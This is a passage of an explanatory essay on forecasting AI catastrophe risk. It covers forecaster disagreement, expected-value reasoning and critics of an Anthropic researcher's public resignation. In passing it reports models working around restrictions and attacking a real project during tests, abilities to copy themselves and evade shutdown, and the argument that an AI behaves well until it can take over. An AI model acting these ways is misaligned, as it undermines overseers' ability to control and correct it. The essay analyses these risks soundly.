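For Yael, D is 0.0153 if evaluators find the abilities and 0.0036 if they don't. Weighting these by how likely she thinks each answer is gives an average of 0.0073. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.538, so the crux gives her about 1.4% as much information. Some questions score zero. In the example in *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's data and code for the study, a sceptic called Eve puts the risk at 3% and would still put it at 3% after a wave of serious AI-assisted cyberattacks.

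Low scores don't prove that people are stubborn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The years to 2030 are also a small part of the time to 2100.

### What would move each group

Participants also said what they would think if particular events happened, however unlikely. The worried group's median started at about 25% and the sceptics' at about 0.1%.

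| If this happens by 2030 | Worried median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on a theoretical way to give AI the right goals | 2% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates | 6% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 40% | 0.20% |
| Evaluators find the self-copying and shutdown-evading abilities | 25% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 1% |

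The worried group passes the test in a straightforward sense, because it named events that would almost eliminate its concern. The sceptics also pass, because going from 0.1% to 1% is a tenfold increase.

Both sides have a weakness, though, because the events that would move each group most are often the opinions of people like themselves. The worried group would choose the experts who decide whether anyone has found a way to give AI the right goals. The best crux for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who were asked about the five safety researchers changing their minds, and who answered, said that it would make no difference to them. That question would be expected to widen the gap between the groups, because if the researchers don't change their minds, the worried participants become more worried and the sceptics stay where they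 are.

Deferring to people you trust is reasonable if they would change their minds only for a good reason, and Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants meant it this way. But if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the group can ignore a lot of evidence.

Some answers were also unstable. One question asked about two AI disasters within three years, the second killing at least 100,000 people or causing at least $10 billion of damage. After ten minutes' thought, the worried group's median estimate of existential catastrophe in that case was 37%. After about an hour it was 17%, lower than their estimate if the disasters never happened, presumably because some of them thought a survivable disaster would frighten governments into acting. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The sceptics' median was only 1.3%, but an expensive software failure that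 killed nobody could count as one of these disasters.

The participants disagreed about what an economic boom would mean for the risk of catastrophe. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 would think catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely, and four wouldn't change their estimate. Each person has to commit to a direction, so the individual forecasts don't support the criticism that the worried can treat any event as confirmation. But a camp whose members commit to opposite directions can always point to someone who was right.

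### Theory and the next thousand years

The two groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The worried participants were more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted examples of AI systems doing something dangerous. Three sceptics said their main disagreement with the other group was over the long chain of events needed for extinction. A worried participant called Teshi replied that survival needs a chain of events too. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would continue to live safely beside something smarter than themselves.

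These preferences affect how quickly each group can respond. A sceptic who waits for demonstrations will ignore many false alarms, but will also be late if the first clear demonstration is a disaster. A worried person who trusts the theory may see a danger early, but may also keep believing in it for years without confirmation.

Their views on the distant future were much closer. At one participant's suggestion, the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in people's well-being.

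| When one of these outcomes happens | Worried median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.) Both groups also gave a probability of about 90% that AI will outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what happens afterwards. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

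Many of the sceptics, then, were not dismissing the danger. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". However, the two groups agree less than they appear to, because the set of outcomes is broad. On whether AI will intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, the median forecast was 12% among the worried and 0.02% among the sceptics. Also, nobody has shown skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead.

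### What has happened to the main crux

The question about self-copying and shutdown stays open until the end of 2030. In late 2025, METR was still working on ways to predict and measure the abilities that could lead to a loss of control, according to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025).

Some relevant evidence arrived in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that a model had attacked a real software project during a test. Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In both cases, models did things outside the test environment that nobody wanted, though neither case amounts to a model copying itself, gathering resources and escaping shutdown.

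Sceptics can reply that tests differ from ordinary use. The institute had turned off some of the model's safeguards, and testers often set up situations likely to bring out bad behaviour. This is a fair reason to doubt that the behaviour is common, though a weaker one for Anthropic's report, which also covers the company's internal use. It doesn't justify ignoring the incidents altogether, because the crux that the sceptics agreed to in 2023 allows evidence from tests that closely simulate real conditions.

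In 2023 a sceptic called James explained why he might not be alarmed by a finding that models have the three abilities. He said that the abilities might be weak, that having them does not imply an intention to do harm, and that people would respond by improving the safeguards. Because he gave these reasons in advance, nobody can accuse him of inventing them as an excuse. But people tend to imagine any finding in a form that fits what they already expect, so those who expect AI to be safe and those who expect it to be dangerous could read the same report in 2030 and both feel vindicated.

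The study also asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving one of a list of famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize Problems. The worried group's median forecast was 10% and the sceptics' was 20%. The answer now looks like a clear yes. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

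Both groups were surprised, the worried group more so. Yet by their own answers, the result should hardly change their estimates. The sceptics had said that such a result would put their median at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the worried group's median would be 20% with it and about 24% without it. They gave these answers in about ten minutes each, and might answer differently now that it has happened. But people who cite the proof as a reason for alarm, or who would have cited a failure to find one as a reason for calm, are relying on evidence that neither group thought informative in 2023.

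### Who has updated since

The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth round, held in April and May 2026. Panel members again estimated how important AI will be by 2040, as they had nine months earlier. They used a scale devised by Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

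| Group | Average level in 2025 | Average level in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts. They also now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. Their median date for AI completing, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours is 2028, while the experts' is 2030.

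About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, but some of them may still have changed their minds a good deal, because one level is the difference between electricity and agriculture. A more worrying result for the panel is that nearly all the progress its experts expected over eight months happened in less than three weeks. When the survey opened, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a human expert 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a new model at 3.1 hours.

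None of this shows that the superforecasters have become more afraid of AI. The scale measures importance, and 70% of them expected AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive.

On the worried side, the AI Futures Project has publicly revised its dates several times. Daniel Kokotajlo's dates had begun to slip before *AI 2027* came out. Around the end of 2025, his median was late 2029 for one milestone on the way to the rapid phase, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say that they were never confident of 2027 and that media reports described the change inaccurately.

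Three months later, Kokotajlo moved his date for the same milestone earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the forecasts became slightly shorter again in August, when the team also added new kinds of evidence. They became considerably shorter in November.

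Such large swings suggest that the evidence is thin, and a reader would have been unwise to plan around any one of these dates. But the reversals are compatible with good forecasting, because the averaging rule implies that a good forecaster's next revision should be hard to predict. Someone who always moves the same way should have moved further to begin with. The AI Futures Project does better on this test than the superforecasters, who underestimated AI progress in the tournament and have since moved upwards. One more upward revision is not enough to show a habit, but several more in a row would suggest that the superforecasters respond to evidence too slowly.

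### Speed and danger

Most of these revisions concern how fast AI will improve, which is easier to measure than whether it will be safe. Someone could change their forecast of AI's abilities every month without ever changing their belief that powerful AI will, or won't, kill everyone. The AI Futures Project's changing dates therefore show that it doesn't ignore evidence about speed, but they don't show what would make its members less afraid of a superintelligent AI once it exists.

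The 2023 study is better evidence on that question, though it covers only 22 people over eight weeks. Unlike the nervous passenger, six of the eleven worried participants lowered their estimates during a period of rapid AI progress, three of them because of how governments and the public were responding. Worried participants had often said that particular new policies would make little difference to their estimates, so they were more responsive than they predicted, or perhaps just less consistent. Some may also have yielded to social pressure from the eleven sceptics in the study.

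The sceptics are harder to judge, because a person at 0.1% has little room to move down and needs a lot of evidence to move up far. Their answers do commit them to a median of about 1% if evaluators find the three dangerous abilities before the end of 2030. If evaluators don't find them, the median worried participant, who started at 25%, should be at about 23%.

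## How likely must a catastrophe be to warrant concern?

A sceptic who raises their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% still thinks it almost certainly won't happen, and a worried person at 23% thinks it probably won't. Both may still have good reason to be concerned, because the concern a danger warrants also depends on how bad it would be and what people could do about it. Clinical psychologists describe anxiety similarly, using a formula associated with the British psychologist Paul Salkovskis.

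Salkovskis, Gregory and colleagues, in *Extending Cognitive-Behavioural Theory and Therapy to Medically Unexplained Symptoms*, explain its four terms using the fear of illness. A patient's anxiety depends on how likely they think the illness is, how severe they think it would be, how well they think they would cope, and how likely they think it is that something else, such as treatment or other people's support, would help. Freeston, Tiplady and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a model of uncertainty distress in the context of Coronavirus (COVID-19)*, describe how the terms combine:

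anxiety = (perceived likelihood × perceived cost) / (perceived coping + perceived rescue)

The man with the tax return could be wrong about any of the four. He may overestimate his chance of losing his home, or how humiliating it would be to live with his brother. He may also underestimate his ability to live through it, or forget that the tax office might let him pay in instalments.

The formula is only a sketch. Its terms have no units, and Freeston and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested it with coping and rescue included. It also describes how anxious people are rather than how anxious they should be. To judge whether concern about AI is warranted, we have to replace each perception in the formula with what the evidence supports.

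Freeston and colleagues argue that some people find not knowing distressing in itself, even when the danger is small. They cite a study of 1,027 Canadians during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, in which people who tolerated uncertainty badly saw the pandemic as more threatening and were more anxious. Some people may be anxious about AI for the same reason, since experts disagree so widely about it, but that disagreement doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

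### What experts estimate

Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios. AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant if progress is slow, but matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks if progress is rapid. The estimates in the middle column below are not conditional on either scenario and come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

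| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | No scenario assumed | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | | 10% |

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced mathematical proofs that seem beyond the abilities of a mere assistant. But the rapid scenario also requires machines that rival the best humans at physical work, so the proofs don't establish that the right-hand column applies.

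The median expert thus expects no such catastrophe this century, even if progress is rapid. To see why a low probability could still matter, suppose the chance is 1%. The world has about 8 billion people, so a catastrophe that kills a tenth of them kills 800 million:

expected deaths = 0.01 × 800 million = 8 million

That is more than the 7 million deaths that James Lewis, the critic of doom predictions, attributes to Covid-19. If the catastrophe killed everyone, expected deaths would be 80 million. The panel's estimates for 2100 imply at least 16 million expected deaths with slow progress and at least 80 million with rapid progress.

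A 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people amounts to at least 8 million expected deaths. That figure is an average over possible futures, and in 99 out of 100 of them the catastrophe kills nobody. Some people reject averaging over outcomes that differ so much, but a government that would act to prevent 8 million certain deaths still needs a reason to ignore a 1% chance of 800 million deaths.

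One possible reason is that the 1% may be unreliable. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports how 1,321 AI researchers answered a survey question about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. People who start from different reference classes can easily differ that much.

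Kauk put the same question to 241 AI language models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence, because the models probably learned their answers from what people have written. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of their explanations.

Some critics think people invent these numbers. Harford (2026) suggests in *The problem with P(doom)* that anyone who finds the question too complicated can "just make up a number". A survey of the public gives this complaint some support.

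### How the wording of a question changes the answer

After its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked several hundred members of the public to estimate, as a percentage, the risk of human extinction by 2100. Their median estimates were close to those of the experts and superforecasters. The researchers then gave the same people a list of rare events and their probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to estimate the extinction risk as a 1-in-X chance.

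| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X | Expected deaths from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 400 million or about 530 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 160 million or about 270 |

The first pair of answers differs by a factor of 750,000. A risk with 160 million expected deaths could justify enormous sacrifices, but one with 270 would hardly justify a new government department.

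The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the researchers later removed the rarest examples from the list. Several people then chose the lowest remaining number. They seem to have meant "very unlikely" and used whichever number expressed that.

People can do the same with percentages. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about human extinction from AI, and then put the chance at about 15%. Most people may use "15%" to mean "probably not", but the figure becomes alarming when multiplied by the world's 8 billion people, which gives 1.2 billion expected deaths.

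The smaller answers aren't necessarily right. A list full of rare events may suggest that the answer is a rare event, just as a percentage scale may suggest a whole number between 1 and 99. Examples can also push an estimate upwards. When Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, she first guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Karger's team is using questions like this one, with known answers, to find out which wordings make people more accurate.

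When Karger gave the interview in 2024, nobody had tried the 1-in-X wording on experts or superforecasters. It may affect them less, because many of them had thought about their numbers beforehand. Until someone tests this, the argument that "even a 1% chance is enough" is weak if its only support is that people said 1% when asked. A sceptic's argument is weak for the same reason if its only support is the answer of 1 in 30 million.

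An estimate is less vulnerable to errors in judging small probabilities if its author built it from larger ones. Joseph Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% comes from six steps with probabilities between 40% and 95%, so he never had to judge directly whether a risk was nearer to 1% or to one in a million. His steps may be wrong for other reasons, but readers can dispute each of them, which they can't do with a 1% estimate given without any steps.

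### Cost and the neglect of probability

Anxious people often exaggerate how bad everyday troubles are, but extinction would be so bad that it is hard to exaggerate. People who also count the generations that would never be born think it would be even worse.

However, worried people can mistake the probability of a smaller disaster for the probability of extinction. The institute's panel also considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. Someone who reads that experts think an AI disaster is more likely than not, and pictures human extinction, is imagining a much less likely event. A catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity would kill at least 16 million times as many people as one that only just meets the 50-death threshold.

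Knowing how bad a catastrophe would be can itself distort judgment. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when an outcome provokes strong emotion, people focus on how bad it is and too little on how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid various risks. To avoid losing $20, the typical answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid a painful electric shock, the typical answer was $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%, an increase of less than half for a risk 99 times as likely.

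The clinical formula multiplies likelihood by severity, so a tiny likelihood should make even a terrible outcome tolerable. Anxiety may not work that way. Milne, Lomax and Freeston (2019), in *A review of the relationship between intolerance of uncertainty and threat appraisal*, found some evidence that the product of the two helps to explain anxiety. But Freeston and colleagues say there is limited evidence that multiplying them predicts anxiety better than adding them. In *The effect of performance pressure and error-feedback on anxiety and performance*, people doing an interception task rated how likely they were to fail and how much failing would matter. Each rating predicted their anxiety, but the two did not interact significantly. If people add likelihood and severity, a terrible enough outcome will keep them anxious however unlikely it becomes.

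Fear of AI could easily lead people to neglect probability, because the catastrophe would be so bad. One way to check is to ask a worried person what they would do differently if the risk were a hundred times smaller. Someone who would want the same laws at 0.2% as at 20% is neglecting probability. So is a calm person who would prepare no more for a 2% risk than for a one-in-a-billion risk.

### Pascal's mugging

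A person can also take probability fully into account and still reach an absurd conclusion, if the stakes are large enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in 2009. In a simplified version, a stranger without a weapon asks for your wallet and promises to repay you by magic with extra days of happy life. You put the chance that he can do it at one in a quadrillion. If he promises 1,000 quadrillion days, then:

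expected gain = (1 / 1 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion days = 1,000 days

A thousand happy days are worth more than a wallet, so by this arithmetic you should hand it over. If you think he is less likely to deliver, he can make up for that by offering more.

Philosophers disagree about exactly where the reasoning fails, but two features of the case look suspicious. You have no evidence for the probability of one in a quadrillion, which is just a number small enough to sound sceptical. You also have no more reason to expect the mugger to reward you for handing over the wallet than to punish you for it, and a punishment of the same size would cancel the expected gain.

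Some arguments about extinction come close to this. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would therefore be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives:

0.00000001 × 10¹⁶ = 100 million lives

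The multiplication is correct, but nobody can measure a change of a millionth of a percentage point in extinction risk, or even tell whether a given policy would raise or lower the risk by that much. A law that slows AI slightly might prevent a disaster, or it might let a more reckless developer take the lead. When the claimed effect is so small, a slight error in estimating the second possibility can reverse the conclusion about whether the law reduces risk.

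The usual case for concern about AI doesn't depend on such numbers. At the panel's 2%, the expected deaths run into the millions even counting only people alive today. People routinely prepare for risks of this size, and would refuse to board a plane with a 2% chance of crashing. They also insure their homes against fire, which is unlikely, so critics are wrong to call an argument a Pascal's mugging just because the catastrophe it describes is improbable.

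The charge of catastrophizing is fair when someone would reach the same conclusion whatever the probability was. If a worried person hears good objections and lowers their estimate from 5% to one in a million and then to one in a trillion, but replies each time that the stakes are still high enough, the evidence no longer affects their conclusion.

Even if the risk of a catastrophe is 10%, the chance that one donor's money prevents it may be one in many millions. That chance is small because one donor is a tiny part of a large effort, as one voter is in an election, so it is no reason to think the danger itself is far-fetched.

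### Coping and rescue

Sceptics often accept that AI will cause harm but expect people to cope with it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI's effects to take decades because organizations are slow to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think this gives people time to find faults and fix them.

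They also think that people can control AI without first making every system trustworthy. Engineers already limit what software can access, monitor it, and build in ways to stop it. Defences can also be placed outside the AI. A request for a persuasive email doesn't always reveal whether the sender is a fraudster, but an email filter can catch the message later.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience measures include better computer security, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few approved companies, because a single failure or theft could then do great damage to a society that had built no other defences.

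Cybercrime is an example of a growing harm that society copes with. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses in 2025, about twice the figure for 2022. The median expert on the institute's panel expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The losses are heavy, but banks refund customers, companies repair their software, and defenders learn something from each attack about what to expect in the next.

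The opposing argument is that people can learn from a failure only if they survive it and can still change course. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that humanity has to succeed on its "first critical try" with an AI capable of taking over. Developers can correct a weaker system after it misbehaves, but a system strong enough to defeat them could stop them from doing so. Tests on weaker systems may not reveal the problem, because an AI that can't yet take over has a reason to behave well until it can.

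Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in 2022 that Yudkowsky had conflated two claims. Christiano agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but argued that people can still learn useful things from experiments and failures before then. Aircraft designers can't give the passengers on a first flight a second chance either, but they can test the wings on the ground. In September 2026 Christiano was less reassuring. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

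So the disagreement is largely about whether the harm will come slowly enough, and in small enough steps, for people to respond. Optimists and pessimists on the institute's panel had a similar disagreement. Both agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

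Governments are already willing to intervene in some cases. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This is some evidence for the optimists, but the government acted after the models were released, and acting after release relies on the first mistake being survivable.

The clinical formula works differently for extinction. A patient can cope with an illness after it begins, and doctors can help. After an extinction, nobody is left to cope or to be rescued. Any coping or rescue has to happen beforehand, so a good estimate of the likelihood of extinction already includes it. If there is a 20% chance that people lose control of a powerful AI, and a 5% chance that they then fail to regain it and die out, the risk of extinction is 1%. A sceptic who accepts the 1% and then discounts it because people are good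 at adapting has counted adaptation twice. If they think people will adapt better than the estimate assumes, they should argue for a figure lower than 5%.

A failure that people can't undo also changes when it makes sense to act. Sunstein, despite his warnings about probability neglect, has argued that it can be worth paying extra to avoid irreversible harm while people are still learning how large the danger is. Delaying a technology deprives people of its benefits in the meantime, and some of them may die. But a society can usually still adopt the technology later, whereas it can't go back and delay after losing control for good.

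### Likely enough to act on

"AI will kill everyone" and "AI is likely enough to kill everyone that we should act" are very different claims. The first requires a probability close to 100%. The second requires only that the probability exceed some threshold, and the threshold depends on the costs of being wrong:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed disaster)

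If sleeping through a fire is 999 times as bad as being woken by a false alarm, a smoke alarm should sound whenever the chance of a fire is above 1 in 1,000. Most of its alarms may then be false even though it is working properly.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) use this kind of reasoning to reply to Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who had attacked research on superforecasters. Forecasting tournaments reward people for predicting events correctly while raising few false alarms. Taleb's priority is to warn of dangers to a whole system, even if that means many false alarms. Tetlock and his co-authors see the two aims as complementary. A superforecaster and an alarmed specialist could therefore agree that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% and still disagree about whether to warn about it.

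The threshold also varies from one action to another. Testing new models for dangerous abilities costs little, so even a small risk can justify it. Halting AI development would be far more expensive and would delay any medical advances that AI might bring, so justifying it requires a higher probability of catastrophe or good evidence that a halt would work. A measure that cuts a 1% risk of extinction by a tenth saves 8 million lives in expectation, which would justify a very expensive measure. If the risk is 1 in 30 million, the same proportional cut saves about 27.

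Many people who want action don't expect doom. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the earlier survey that Kauk used, the median researcher put the risk at only 5%. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, but a person can consistently hold both views.

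Some sceptics use an even lower threshold, such as the one in the 2023 adversarial collaboration who called 1% a high risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the sceptics' median estimate as 0.12%. If the catastrophe killed everyone, even that probability would mean nearly 10 million expected deaths. Karger suspects that worried and sceptical forecasters would agree on some policies, such as making AI companies liable for harm, despite their different estimates, though he had not asked them.

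A critic who shows that an AI catastrophe is unlikely has therefore answered people who say it will happen, but not people who say a 2% chance is too high. Worried people can also confuse the two claims. The institute's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. That chance may be enough to justify safety tests, but someone who stops saving for retirement because of it is acting as though it were close to 100%.

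## Which published charges of catastrophizing hold up?

In public arguments, people easily lose the difference between saying that AI will kill everyone and saying that it could. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. Five days later the thread had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Critics called him vague, inexperienced, a member of an organized network and the product of an "AI psychosis factory". Only some of these charges give a reason to doubt what he wrote, because the rest just describe him.

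### What Coxon claimed

Coxon made several claims that need different kinds of evidence. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, is acting responsibly. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that he also predicted superhuman systems that can hack anything and acquire real power, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

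The claim about what AI developers believe has the best support. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people want, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how two other Anthropic safety researchers backed Coxon's account. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo.

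That shows what some senior people at Anthropic believe, but not whether they are right. They work together and know the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates would be. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out that Hubinger gave a personal estimate, not a measurement, and that many serious researchers put the risk far lower. Hubinger added that the risk from present models is low. He is worried about a superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves.

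Coxon's accusation of irresponsibility is less well supported. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared the pressure to race would make it cut corners. He may think joining the race is irresponsible in itself, in which case he doesn't need an example of a skipped test. But anyone who took the thread as a report of misconduct he had witnessed misunderstood it.

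### What three critics objected to

Three of the longer replies are by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist; Philip Ball, a science writer, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*; and Nathan Hamiel, who writes about the risks of new technology. Each reply mixes objections to the argument with remarks about the people who make it.

| Critic | Objections to evidence or reasoning | Remarks about state of mind, group or motives |
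|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Nobody has explained convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would kill every last person. People at AI companies may know little about the world beyond their technology. | Coxon seems to be a member of the doomer "party", whose members are good at getting publicity and money. |
| Ball | Journalists assumed that people who build AI must know whether it will kill us. The warnings are not new. | Coxon is a junior researcher. The industry has "groomed" the public, and now believes its own myth of genius. |
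| Hamiel | The prediction depends on technology that doesn't exist. Believers never give details. Being unable to rule something out is not evidence for it. | Coxon has inhaled the fumes of a "psychosis factory". Doomers live in bubbles and crave attention, and the companies profit from fear. |

Marcus is the most careful of the three about what Coxon is qualified to say. He accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at the two companies think, but doubts his expertise on much else. He also corrects critics who had called Coxon an entry-level employee or, without real evidence, a Democratic operative. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job" (Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). But according to Axios, Coxon had spent four months at Anthropic after more than two years at OpenAI.

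Ball's best point is that someone who trains AI models knows how they behave in tests but isn't necessarily an expert on how armies, hospitals or governments would respond to an attack. Many people believed Coxon because of where he had worked, so it is fair to ask how much his work qualified him to judge. The software engineer Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, defends this kind of question under the heading "A reference check is not an ad hominem".

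But Ball then argues that the real answer to Coxon and Hubinger is about framing, not numbers or probabilities. The AI industry may well have shaped how people talk about the danger, but we can't work out how likely the danger is from who framed the debate. Ball's argument therefore can't support the article's title, which promises that we won't die from AI.

### Tone, loyalty and money

Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* recommends reading Coxon's most alarming sentence by a campfire with a torch under your chin. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "fomenting fear". Both complaints are about how he sounded and how he affected his audience. An accurate warning of extinction would frighten people too, so neither these complaints nor Hamiel's remark about psychosis shows a mistake in his argument.

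Fear can spread without any real danger. The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026) opens with a first-person account of how the writer, then a student, ran into a packed computer lab with some friends and announced that a virus was spreading. People screamed and pulled out cables, and the students couldn't stop the panic. Lichtenberg describes a similar process, the "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it repeated. He adds that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a message very similar to Coxon's, his post drew 6.1 million views. Coxon's audience was far bigger, probably because public anger about data centres and news of AI systems escaping from tests had made people more receptive. The size of his audience is not evidence for or against his claim.

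Psychologists add little to the diagnosis of catastrophizing. Marcus, whom Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* calls a psychology expert, doesn't base his main objections on psychology. The psychologist Iris Berent's explanation of why stories of robot rebellion appeal to people would hold even if a rebellion were likely, so it isn't a reason to revise Hubinger's 10% estimate.

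The charge that Coxon was marketing Anthropic is weak because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, credits him for giving them up, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. Giving up money is good evidence that he is sincere, but he could still be wrong.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026), who also works on AI, accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt but says that Coxon was a doomer before he joined either company and that a network of like-minded people helped to publicize his exit. A Chinese article by 尹John (2026), *Anthropic研究员因担心AGI失控而辞职*, is consistent with part of this account, since it says Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. If Goertzel is right, Coxon didn't learn to fear AI from what he saw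 at work, and people who saw him as an insider converted by the evidence should give his resignation less weight. The origin of his belief is relevant because people were using the story of his conversion as evidence, so raising it here is not a genetic fallacy.

Marcus also argues that ten years of talk about doom have made AI companies richer and more powerful, since investors take the danger as a sign of how good the technology is. That may be the most important practical objection in the dispute, but it is about the effects of the warning, not its accuracy. The same is true of what Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call the Distraction Argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical review. According to this argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing. Someone could accept this argument completely and still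 put the chance of extinction at 10%. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, likewise advise people to look less at the worst possible consequences and more at how AI is built into society.

### Too many steps

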